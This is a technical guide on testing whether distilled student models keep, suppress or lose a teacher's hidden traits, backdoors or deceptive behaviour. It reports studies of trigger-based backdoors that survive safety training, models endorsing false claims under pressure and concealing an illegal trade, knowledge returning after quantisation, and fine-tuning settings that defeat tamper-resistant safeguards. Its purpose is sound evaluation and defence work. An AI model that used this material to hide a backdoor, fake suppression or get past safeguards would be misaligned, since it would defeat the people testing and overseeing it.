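| Versions | Shift on forgotten subject | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 barely changed | Up to 0.08% | Up to 0.93% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
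| 5 changed mainly around the subject | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| 3 damaged throughout | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

Across the 11 versions, those with a larger shift on the forgotten subject tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030), so a large shift is not a sign that the knowledge has gone. The correlation also depends heavily on the three versions that barely changed, which had almost no accuracy to regain because they had forgotten almost nothing.

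The shift on general text is more useful because it helps distinguish collapse from strong resistance to relearning. The three damaged versions regained almost nothing, and their large shifts on general text suggest that collapse was the reason. Their perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, had also risen by a factor of a hundred or more, so a tester could detect this kind of collapse from perplexity alone, with much less work.

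Distillation is meant to change a student's general behaviour, so a large shift on general text may be normal in a healthy student. The shift in a student distilled from a clean teacher provides a baseline. A student that began from random weights has no meaningful earlier state to compare with, so neither of these methods applies to it.

### Finding an unnamed trait in the weight changes

The SALVE method searches distillation data for a hidden trait without being told what the trait is. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the trait in the students' weights. They have one teacher produce datasets for several different tasks, then fine-tune a separate copy of the teacher's base model on each. Learning to summarise news changes the weights differently from learning to write code, but a teacher's hidden love of owls should change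 every copy in much the same way.

Their method, STIFLE, therefore looks for the most consistent direction among the weight changes. Roughly, it divides the average change in each direction by how much that change varies between datasets. Suppose three copies move as follows:

| Direction | Changes in the three copies | Average | Variance | Average / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful skill | 2, 6, 10 | 6 | 10.67 | 0.56 |
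| Hidden trait | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |

A plain average would point mostly towards the useful skill, but the trait dominates after the division. The full method also handles directions that vary together. Egan and colleagues prove that it finds the trait if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and varies independently of the skills.

They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with hidden animal preferences and ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals and maths reasoning. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine copies and removed it from the tenth. The preference disappeared, and performance barely fell on the tasks they scored.

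To learn what an unknown direction represents, the researchers kept subtracting it after it was cancelled. At about five to eight times the amount needed to cancel it, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. It also named the animal when asked for its least favourite. By then the subtraction had reversed the direction, so the output showed which animal the trait concerned, but not whether the original student liked or disliked it. A tester would have to check that with ordinary questions.

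STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. Running it on copies trained by a teacher without a hidden trait would show what amplifying a direction does when there is no trait to find. A tester with only one finished student can't use the method, because measuring consistency requires more than one weight change. A developer can make the necessary copies as the team did, by splitting the distillation data by task and training a small set of added weights on each part.

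The team gave the teacher the same system prompt for every task, so the trait was probably more consistent than one that emerged by accident. They leave testing backdoors to future work. A triggered behaviour might affect some datasets strongly and others hardly at all, and STIFLE would then treat it like any other skill.

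## Tests that wrongly cleared a model

Every kind of test described so far can miss a behaviour that a student still has. In the cases below, a better test exposed this kind of mistake or showed how easily a tester could have made it. Three cases involve distilled students, and the rest involve models that developers had fine-tuned or put through unlearning.

### A scorer that recognised only one sentence

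The most direct case is from Mansurov and colleagues, who distilled students from backdoored teachers that refused in one fixed sentence. They first scored the students with the standard measure for backdoors, which counts a response only if it contains that sentence word for word. All 64 combinations of student, trigger and distillation channel scored 0.0%.

Those scores suggested that no student had inherited the backdoor. But when a language model judged whether each response was a refusal, the refusal rate reached 85.5% in the worst case. The students were refusing in different words, sometimes with stock refusals and sometimes by claiming not to understand the question. In 14 of the 60 refusals that the team examined from the larger Qwen student, the response gave the trigger itself as the reason, for example that "BadMagic" is not valid in a database query. A reviewer could easily mistake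 those for ordinary input checks.

Word-for-word copying is a very strict standard. In the Gemma 4B student that learned from probabilities on Dolly, the teacher's sentence had an average log-probability of −0.58 per token, or a probability of about 0.56. If the sentence is 20 tokens long, the chance of sampling all of it is 0.56^20, or roughly one in 100,000. Ignoring capitals and punctuation made no difference because the whole sentence still had to match. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" caught more refusals, but it missed others and flagged some ordinary answers.

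Mansurov and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o mini, in three ways:

- On the teachers, which did use the fixed sentence, its refusal rate was within one percentage point of the exact-match rate.
- On 50 randomly chosen responses, it agreed with human labels 98% of the time.
- On the undistilled models, which had no backdoor, it found very few refusals.

The teachers are the easiest case because all their refusals use the same sentence. The human check is more relevant to paraphrases, but with one disagreement in 50, the true agreement could be as low as about 90%. An error of that size would matter only for differences of a few points.

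The refusal score of exactly zero in every condition should have raised the suspicion that the scorer was missing refusals, because even ordinary models occasionally refuse a harmless prompt. Reading 20 triggered responses from the worst-affected student would have revealed about 17 refusals.

### Ten examples or twenty-five

A relearning test can mislead just as badly if it uses only one amount of training. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove a disposition from two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen. When the system prompt told the models to please the user, they often endorsed a false belief that they did not express when asked neutrally.

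One method was self-distillation, in which the original model answered each question without pressure to please and a copy learned to give the same answer under pressure. The teacher and student therefore had the same starting weights, so the result applies most directly to students that share an initialisation with their teacher. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights that a developer can later merge into the main weights.

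Tang and Khanna then fine-tuned the students on pressured questions paired with deceptive answers, one pair per step. The table shows how often the models endorsed the user's false claim on new questions. Before any removal, the rates were 71.1% for QwQ and 63.1% for DeepSeek's model. "Hardened" students had also trained against simulated relearning attacks.

| Student | Before the attack | 10 pairs | 25 pairs | 50 pairs |
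|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, separate adapter | 1.1% | 65.2% | 85.7% | 72.5% |
| QwQ, merged adapter | – | 2.2% and 3.3% (two runs) | 88.3% | – |
| QwQ, hardened | 3.3% | 4.0% | 85.7% | – |
| DeepSeek's model | 4.9% | 82.5% | 56.3% | – |
| DeepSeek's model, hardened | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.3% | 67.0% |

After ten pairs, a tester would have judged the merged QwQ student highly resistant, but another 15 pairs reversed that result. The hardened version of DeepSeek's model still looked fairly resistant after 25 pairs, but not after 50. A longer attack also isn't always stronger, since the unhardened version showed more of the behaviour after ten pairs than after 25. The tester therefore needs the whole relearning curve, continued well beyond the first flat stretch.

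A score can stay flat while the weights are changing, because the false answer may become steadily more likely but not appear until it is more likely than the honest one. Merging may also have delayed the false answer's return because the attacker had to start a new adapter. A new adapter normally has no effect on the model at first, whereas the old one already controlled the behaviour.

An automatic text matcher produced these rates, and it flagged too many answers as deceptive. Tang and Khanna audited a sample from after the ten-pair attacks and found that 52% of the flagged answers were actually deceptive when the attack had reused pairs from the removal training. The 88.3% may therefore overstate how much of the behaviour returned, but even half that rate would be far above 2% or 3%.

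The low score after ten pairs was suspect for two reasons. First, merging an adapter leaves the model's calculations essentially unchanged, so it couldn't have removed a behaviour that ten pairs brought back in the unmerged version. Second, a probe on the students' activations could still tell prompts containing the pressure to please from neutral ones with 93% to 99% accuracy, almost as well as in the original models. The main change in the activations was a shift late in the network, opposite to the one that pressure normally caused. Tang and Khanna suggest that a few training steps can cancel such a shift.

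The contents of the ten pairs mattered too. Another QwQ student, trained on a different selection of examples, endorsed false claims on 2.6% of questions after one training run on ten pairs and 18.3% after another. Only three of those pairs involved pleasing the user, the subject of most test questions. When all ten pairs did, the rate was 79.9%.

The test questions were also too narrow to catch most of the QwQ student's remaining deception. Before any attack, the student's deception rate in an audit was 0.7%, down from 66.6% in the original model, but 270 of the 286 questions were about pleasing the user. Tang and Khanna also tried prompts in which the model played a character who misstates facts to someone who doesn't know them. On these, the student lied 20.9% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the original.

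### Knowledge that returned when the weights were rounded

Developers often quantise a finished model, rounding its weights so that they take up less memory. Rounding adds no information about any subject, so if knowledge returns after rounding, the model must have kept it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on models that had undergone unlearning but not distillation. The models had learned either the Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles, and the team used several methods to make them forget. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every method shown included some training to protect general ability.

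| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never-trained baseline | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

At full precision, the unlearned models seemed to know no more of the novels than the baseline. After 4-bit rounding, three of the four reproduced much of the text, while the baseline's score barely changed. Across both datasets and all the unlearning methods that protected general ability, the average share of knowledge that remained rose from 21% to 83%. Two 4-bit rounding methods that were more sophisticated gave similar results on the news articles.

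Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery with the rounding formula:

step = largest weight / 2^(number of bits − 1)

rounded weight = step × (weight / step, rounded to the nearest whole number)

If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 30 to 33.

| Precision | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
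| Full | 30 | 33 |
| 8-bit | 29.69 | 32.81 |
| 4-bit | 25 | 25 |

Rounding to 4 bits makes the weight's values before and after unlearning identical, so the effect of unlearning disappears. Some weights near a rounding boundary will still differ, but if most changes are small compared with the rounding step, the rounded model will closely resemble the model before unlearning.

Unlearning often uses learning rates so low that rounding the weights might erase the changes it made. Popular unlearning benchmarks use rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the pretraining of Llama 3 8B. A tester who has the weights from before and after unlearning can check directly how many would round to the same value.

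The team also tried a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. This cut the 4-bit score for gradient ascent with a KL penalty from 75.6 to 16.4. But with gradient ascent and retained text, the model's score on general factual questions fell from 6.7 to 0.0. The method was also very sensitive to its settings.

### A deployed student that failed after quantisation

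In 2025 a similar failure affected a distilled student in public use. Perplexity, an AI search company, had further trained DeepSeek's R1 to stop it refusing or evading questions on topics politically sensitive in China. It also released a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which it describes as a distilled version of the result. On the model's page, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, Perplexity reports a score of 0.2 on a censorship test, compared with 80.53 for DeepSeek's own distilled Llama. The test had more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and both human annotators and language-model judges scored the answers.

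Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested the model without a fixed list of questions. They prefilled the start of its reasoning so that it would list forbidden topics, then used those topics to search for more. To confirm each topic, they had the model write six requests about it and then try to answer them without the prefill. They counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at least half the time.

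The 8-bit quantised version refused on 10 groups of topics, such as human rights and the Chinese political system, while the full-precision version refused on none of them. Perplexity's public service gave similar refusals. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service had been running the 8-bit version, although the company had evaluated the full-precision one during development. Rager and colleagues report that Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

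This appears to be the only documented case of a test wrongly clearing a deployed student, and the behaviour that returned was an unwanted refusal. There seems to be no public report of a developer clearing a deployed student of a dangerous capability or a backdoor and later finding that the student had it. Such cases could easily go unreported, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

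The cause is less certain than in the unlearning experiments, where 8-bit rounding changed little. A forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, suggests that the effect of the training was so fragile that small rounding errors could undo it. One commenter proposes the same mechanism as Zhang and colleagues, that rounding cancels the further training. Another points out that DeepSeek trained R1 at low precision, so quantising may partly restore its original behaviour. That may apply to the full-size model, but it can't directly explain the smaller one, which is built on Llama.

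Rounding a student's weights can restore the behaviour it started with only if those weights are still close to a checkpoint that had the behaviour. A student that began from random weights has no such checkpoint, so this form of recovery is much less likely. None of these studies tested pruned students. Since pruning also changes the weights, a developer who prunes or quantises a student after testing it needs to repeat the tests on the version users will receive.

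### Backdoors that survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can pass safety evaluations and still have a backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they trained models, without using distillation, to behave maliciously only when a trigger appeared. They then applied standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

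The backdoored models seemed safe in ordinary evaluations but still responded to the trigger. Adversarial training sometimes made this worse by teaching them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to set off by accident. When bad behaviour fell on the training inputs, evaluators should therefore have doubted that it was gone until they had tested other inputs.

Later work on distilled students, described earlier, supports the warning with one limit. Backdoors passed to students through logit distillation on clean data, but almost never through small sets of sampled text. Quantisation is another risk. One comment on the Perplexity post cites a 2023 paper in which researchers built a model whose backdoor worked only after 8-bit rounding. No trigger phrase would have exposed that backdoor in the full-precision model.

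Training against one known trigger can also suppress a behaviour more widely. Tang and Khanna tested the QwQ student on three rewordings of the instruction to please the user that it had not seen in training. Under these instructions, the original model endorsed false claims on 31.5% to 75.2% of questions, and the student on at most 3.0%. In a simulated trading job, however, none of their methods made a model that had made an illegal trade less likely to conceal it. Success with reworded triggers is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is suppressed in a different kind of situation.

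### Safeguards that held only against familiar attacks

When developers claim that a safeguard will survive fine-tuning, the claim is only as strong as the attacks used to test it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks while it trains a model to resist them. The researchers tested it without distillation, using 26 attacks on biosecurity safeguards and 24 on those for chemical security and cybersecurity. Most attacks ran for 500 steps.

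The researchers concluded that durable safeguards are achievable, but found that TAR's resistance varied when an attacker trained only a small set of added weights or used some learning rates that were absent from TAR's training. How much the test attacks differ from those simulated in training is therefore more informative than how many there are. The TAR model that Che and colleagues attacked resisted fairly well, but had lost much of its general ability.

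Tang and Khanna trained their hardened students with a method modelled on TAR, which makes these students the closest evidence on distilled models. The training simulated attacks that used the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001. The table shows how often the students endorsed false claims after training on ten pairs at various learning rates.

| Learning rate of the attack | QwQ | DeepSeek's model |
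|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| 0.00003 | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001 (simulated in training) | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.0002 | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.0003 | 72.9% | 49.5% |

The students resisted the simulated attack and weaker ones, but tripling the learning rate defeated the safeguard. An attack with SGD recovered nothing, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In QwQ, simulating attacks at learning rates of both 0.0001 and 0.0003 during training roughly halved the damage at the higher rate, to 37.7%. But the student then kept only four of the ten secrets it was supposed to keep, while the original model kept nine.

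A tester should be suspicious when a developer evaluates a safeguard with the same optimiser and learning rate used to train it. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tools for attacking models whose weights are public, reduces the risk of wrongly clearing a model by searching for suitable settings for each combination of attack and model. The paper uses these tools to run nine attacks on 21 models.

### Which tests have misled most

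The table ranks the tests by how often they wrongly cleared a model in the studies covered so far, giving more weight to evidence from distilled students. The order is a rough judgement because it also depends on which tests researchers chose to examine.

| Rank | Test | What the better test found | Evidence from distilled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary prompts | Fine-tuning or a trigger brought the behaviour back in many models | Direct: Lee and colleagues' output-matched student relearned quickly |
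| 2 | Relearning with one amount of data or one group of settings | More examples or a higher learning rate restored the behaviour | Direct: the self-distilled students of Tang and Khanna |
| 3 | Matching exact wording | A judge found refusals that the matcher had missed | Direct, from one study: Mansurov and colleagues |
| 4 | Testing at a different precision from the released version | The behaviour returned after rounding | Direct, from one deployed model: Rager and colleagues |
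| 5 | Searching for prompts and other inputs | Fine-tuning recovered much more | Limited: the Harry Potter student passed one prompt test but failed others |
| 6 | Probes and the logit lens | A different probe or fine-tuning found what the first reading missed | None |

Ordinary prompts come first because they have wrongly cleared nearly every kind of suppressed model. A misleading relearning test may do more harm, because testers are more likely to treat its result as final. Relearning tests can also mislead when a collapsed model fails to relearn anything.

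### Mistaking an absent behaviour for a suppressed one

The opposite error is to conclude that a student has only suppressed a behaviour when the student has lost it or never had it. A developer might then discard a safe student or spend heavily on removing a behaviour that isn't there.

Fine-tuning can cause this error by teaching the behaviour. When Tang and Khanna trained the original QwQ and DeepSeek models on the same ten deceptive pairs, the models endorsed false claims on 43.6% and 30.6% of the questions where they had not done so before. A student that reached 40% after this fine-tuning might therefore have learned much of the behaviour during the test. A never-trained baseline might learn it more slowly, because the original models already had the disposition on other questions, but this would need to be tested.

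Scoring can also exaggerate how much of a behaviour remains. After NPO, the text matcher still flagged 20.6% of QwQ's answers, but an audit put the true rate of deception at 2.5%. Most of the flagged answers kept the flattering tone without endorsing the false claim.

More sensitive measures carry the same risk. In Mansurov and colleagues' Gemma 4B student, trained on sampled Dolly answers, the average per-token probability of the teacher's refusal sentence rose from 0.04 before distillation to about 0.25 after it. Yet the student still refused only 1.5% of prompts with the common-word trigger, the same as before distillation. It may have picked up some of the teacher's phrasing without the backdoor, and comparing it with a student of a clean teacher would help show whether that was the reason.

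## Reaching a verdict from the results

The tester now has results from several kinds of test, and some of them may conflict. Together they have to lead to one of four verdicts:

- **Present:** the student shows the behaviour in ordinary use more often than the never-trained baseline does.
- **Suppressed:** the behaviour is missing from ordinary use, but it came back clearly more easily than the baseline could learn it.
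- **Absent up to the stated budget:** the student had no head start over the baseline, in tests that did bring the behaviour back in a positive control.
- **Undetermined:** the results support none of the other three.

### The decision order

One sound positive result rules out absence, however many other tests failed. The tester therefore works through the results in this order:

1. Check that the tests work on the teacher and the positive control. Ignore negative results from any test that fails this check.
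2. Compare ordinary outputs. If the student shows the behaviour more often than the baseline, it is present, even at a rate of one in 10,000. Report the rate.
3. Look at elicitation. If an input or a change to the activations drew the behaviour out of the student, and an equally hard search on the baseline did not, the behaviour is suppressed. If a trigger was needed, name it.
4. Look at relearning. If the student relearned clearly faster than the baseline, and better general training doesn't explain the lead, the behaviour is suppressed.
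5. Look at the probes, which can also reveal suppression but need more interpretation.
6. If nothing so far has settled the matter, ask whether the relearning results show that the student and the baseline are equivalent. If they do, and the tests covered every route by which the behaviour could have reached the student, the verdict is absent up to the stated budget.
7. Otherwise, the verdict is undetermined.

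A tester who runs many tests will sometimes get a positive result by luck. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The tester should repeat any lone positive result with new questions and seeds before calling the behaviour suppressed. Running more tests doesn't make a false verdict of absence more likely in the same way, because that verdict requires a negative result on every test.

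### When the tests disagree

When a probe does better on the student than on the baseline, but the student relearns no faster, the verdict depends on what information the probe extracts. If the probe in the earlier chemicals example scored 90% on the student and 55% on the baseline, anyone with the student's weights could use it to recover most of the facts that the student no longer states. That knowledge is suppressed, even if fine-tuning restores it slowly.

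Other probes, such as the one on the small distilled network, detect only a sign of past exposure. After such a result, the tester should change the activations along the probe's direction and run a longer relearning test with more kinds of data. If either test brings the behaviour back in the student but not in the baseline, the behaviour is suppressed. If neither does, and the relearning results show that the student and baseline are equivalent, the verdict is "absent up to the budget", and the tester reports the probe result alongside it. Without these further tests, the verdict is "undetermined".

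If the student relearns the behaviour quickly but a probe finds no trace of it, the behaviour is suppressed rather than lost, because it is easy to probe the wrong part of the model. The verdict is the same if a prompt brings out the behaviour but fine-tuning is slow to restore it, since the student may have been trained in a way that makes it resist fine-tuning.

A student may also relearn the behaviour more slowly than the baseline. The student may be damaged, or fine-tuning may first have to undo the suppression, so the delay doesn't show that distillation removed the behaviour especially thoroughly. If the student is just as slow to learn an unrelated task, general damage is the likely cause. The verdict should stay undetermined until the tester has explained the delay.

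If the student relearns the behaviour faster than a model trained from scratch on filtered data, but no faster than the student of a clean teacher, the behaviour is suppressed. It probably came from the checkpoint both students started from, not from the teacher, so changing the teacher wouldn't help.

### Showing that two models are equivalent

A verdict of absent requires evidence that the student and the baseline relearn at about the same speed. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a test with very few seeds will rarely detect even a large difference. In equivalence testing, the tester instead assumes there is a difference that matters until the data show otherwise. The tester chooses the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

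In an invented example, the baseline takes 260 steps on average to relearn a behaviour and the student takes 240, each with a standard deviation of 30 steps between seeds. Before the test, the tester set the margin at 52 steps, a fifth of the baseline's expected 260, because saving that much training would make little difference to someone trying to restore the behaviour.

With n seeds for each model, the 90% interval is:

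difference ± t × 30 × √(2/n)

Here t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the number of seeds.

| Seeds for each model | Half-width of the interval | 90% interval (student − baseline) | p-value for a difference | Within ±52 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.86 × 30 × √(2/5) ≈ 35 | −55 to 15 | 0.32 | No |
| 10 | 1.73 × 30 × √(2/10) ≈ 23 | −43 to 3 | 0.15 | Yes |

Neither row shows a significant difference. But with five seeds the student could plausibly be 55 steps faster, which is more than the margin, so the verdict is undetermined. With ten seeds, the same averages show equivalence.

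The tester uses a 90% interval instead of the more familiar 95% because equivalence requires two claims to hold, that the student is at most 52 steps faster and that it is at most 52 steps slower. Allowing a 5% chance of error for each claim gives a 90% interval. Because both claims have to pass, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

Ten seeds per model would not always be enough. If the true difference is 20 steps, a test with ten seeds shows equivalence about three times in four, and a test with 12 does so about four times in five. The tester also has to score the models often enough. The doubling schedule suggested for relearning curves has no measurement between steps 128 and 256, so it couldn't distinguish 240 steps from 260, but scoring every ten steps in that range could.

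The same margin can lead to other verdicts:

| 90% interval (student − baseline) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −150 to −90 | The student's lead is larger than the margin, so the behaviour is suppressed |
| −80 to −30 | The lead is real but may or may not exceed the margin, so the verdict is undetermined |
| −40 to −5 | The lead is real but too small to matter, so the relearning results support absence |

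The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any student will pass if the margin is wide enough. The margin also has to be much smaller than the positive control's lead over the baseline. If the positive control relearns in 40 steps, its lead is 220 steps, and a margin of 52 steps is about a quarter of that. With a margin of 230 steps, the tester could declare even the positive control equivalent to the baseline.

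For a disposition, the margin can be a difference in rates, such as three percentage points in how often each model deletes files unprompted.

### A null result on political censorship

In July 2026 CTGT, an AI company, announced that a student model had not picked up its teacher's tendency to refuse or distort answers about topics that are politically sensitive in China. CTGT's founder describes the experiment in a forum post (cgorlla, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*). The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the student was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and the training covered only finance problems.

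CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese topic with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. CTGT then measured the difference in scores within each pair, so that a model that answers all difficult history questions badly would not seem biased about China.

The teacher's average gap was 45.45 points. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a security company's summary of the release, gives the gaps for the other models. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.43 before training and −1.39 after training with DeepSeek's help. CTGT also trained a control student in the same way but without DeepSeek, and its gap was 0.26. Applying the transfer ratio that König and colleagues used:

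(−1.39 − 0.26) / (45.45 − 0.43) = −1.65 / 45.02 ≈ −0.04

The student therefore moved very slightly away from its teacher. According to the post, every student was within 1 point of its base model, but by Penligent's figures this student was 1.82 points away.

Penligent reports no statistically significant transfer, which doesn't establish equivalence. Neither account gives a margin or a confidence interval for the students, but the teacher's result allows a rough estimate of the interval. According to cgorlla, the teacher's gap was about 7 standard deviations from chance, which implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the student's gap were equally uncertain, its 90% interval would run from about −12 to 9 points. That interval would rule out a student that had inherited half of the teacher's gap, but not one that had inherited a tenth. The real interval is probably narrower, because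 the student's answers are likely to vary less than the teacher's. But the rough estimate leaves out differences between training runs, which were large in the agent experiments.

The scoring is also better suited to detecting large effects than small ones. The judges' scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores, but judges could achieve that mostly by telling very evasive answers from full ones, so it is weak evidence that they can detect a difference of one or two points.

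DeepSeek also had little opportunity to influence the student. It wrote a short hint at the point where the student first went wrong, and the student then trained on roughly the next 100 tokens of its own corrected reasoning. Penligent counts only 176 such examples. The control student, which wrote its own hints, scored within a point of the DeepSeek-taught student on a finance test in each of three runs. If DeepSeek's hints taught hardly any more finance than the student's own hints did, it isn't surprising that they didn't teach censorship either.

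Some commenters on the post called the result self-evident, because none of the training data concerned China. Others replied that this was deliberate, since CTGT was looking for the hidden transfer that *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes. They are right about the purpose, but the teacher and student started from different weights, which usually makes such transfer much weaker. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a student built on Qwen next, which would be more informative if the two models are closely related.

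The student doesn't show the teacher's behaviour on these prompts. CTGT measured only the answers to prompts, so we can't tell whether the behaviour is suppressed or absent. Absence seems more likely, given the different starting weights and the small amount of teaching. CTGT published the prompts and answers, so outside researchers can check the scoring. They can't run a relearning test, because CTGT hasn't released these students' trained weights.

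### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge the verdict and repeat the tests.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | The exact checkpoint, whether the teacher shares it, any pruning or noise, and the checkpoint's own score on the target |
| Channel | Whether the student learned from sampled text, probabilities or something else, with the number of examples and the filters used |
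| Baselines | How the developer trained each one, what the filter removed, and how closely its size and amount of training match the student's |
| Controls | How the tester made the positive control, and what each test found in it |
| Budget | The prompts, fine-tuning data, steps, optimisers and learning rates tried |
| Scoring | The questions, the scoring method, its agreement with human labels, and the margin |
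| Seeds | The number of distillation runs and of fine-tuning runs, given separately, with the result of each |

The CTGT case shows why the channel needs a precise description. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company used DeepSeek's outputs as training data. A reader could easily take that to mean thousands of complete answers, which would make the null result look much stronger. The headline is also misleading, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost no censorship gap before training and so there was little to undo.

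The report should also identify the version tested, including its numerical precision, system prompt and chat template. For the invented example above, the verdict might read:

"We judge the behaviour absent, based on tests of up to 500 fine-tuning steps on 4,000 examples, with five learning rates and two optimisers. The ten students relearned it 20 steps faster than the ten baselines. The 90% interval runs from 43 steps faster to 3 steps slower, which is within the 52-step margin we set in advance. The positive control relearned it in 40 steps."

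### Changes that call for a new test

A verdict applies only to the version the tester examined. If the developer then fine-tunes, prunes or quantises the student, or merges it with an adapter, the tester should repeat the elicitation and relearning tests. A new student distilled from this one needs its own tests.

Other changes, such as a new system prompt, chat template, set of tools or source of documents, alter what the student receives but not its weights. The relearning results still hold after such a change, but the tester should repeat the ordinary prompts and the elicitation tests with the new setup. A document search, for example, could supply the knowledge that the student lacks. The product would then show the behaviour even though the verdict on the weights was correct.

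The verdict can also become outdated even if the student doesn't change. If researchers publish a stronger attack, the tester should try it on the student, the baseline and the positive control. A developer who offers a student through a website and later releases its weights should reconsider the budget, because outsiders can then fine-tune the student for as long as they like.
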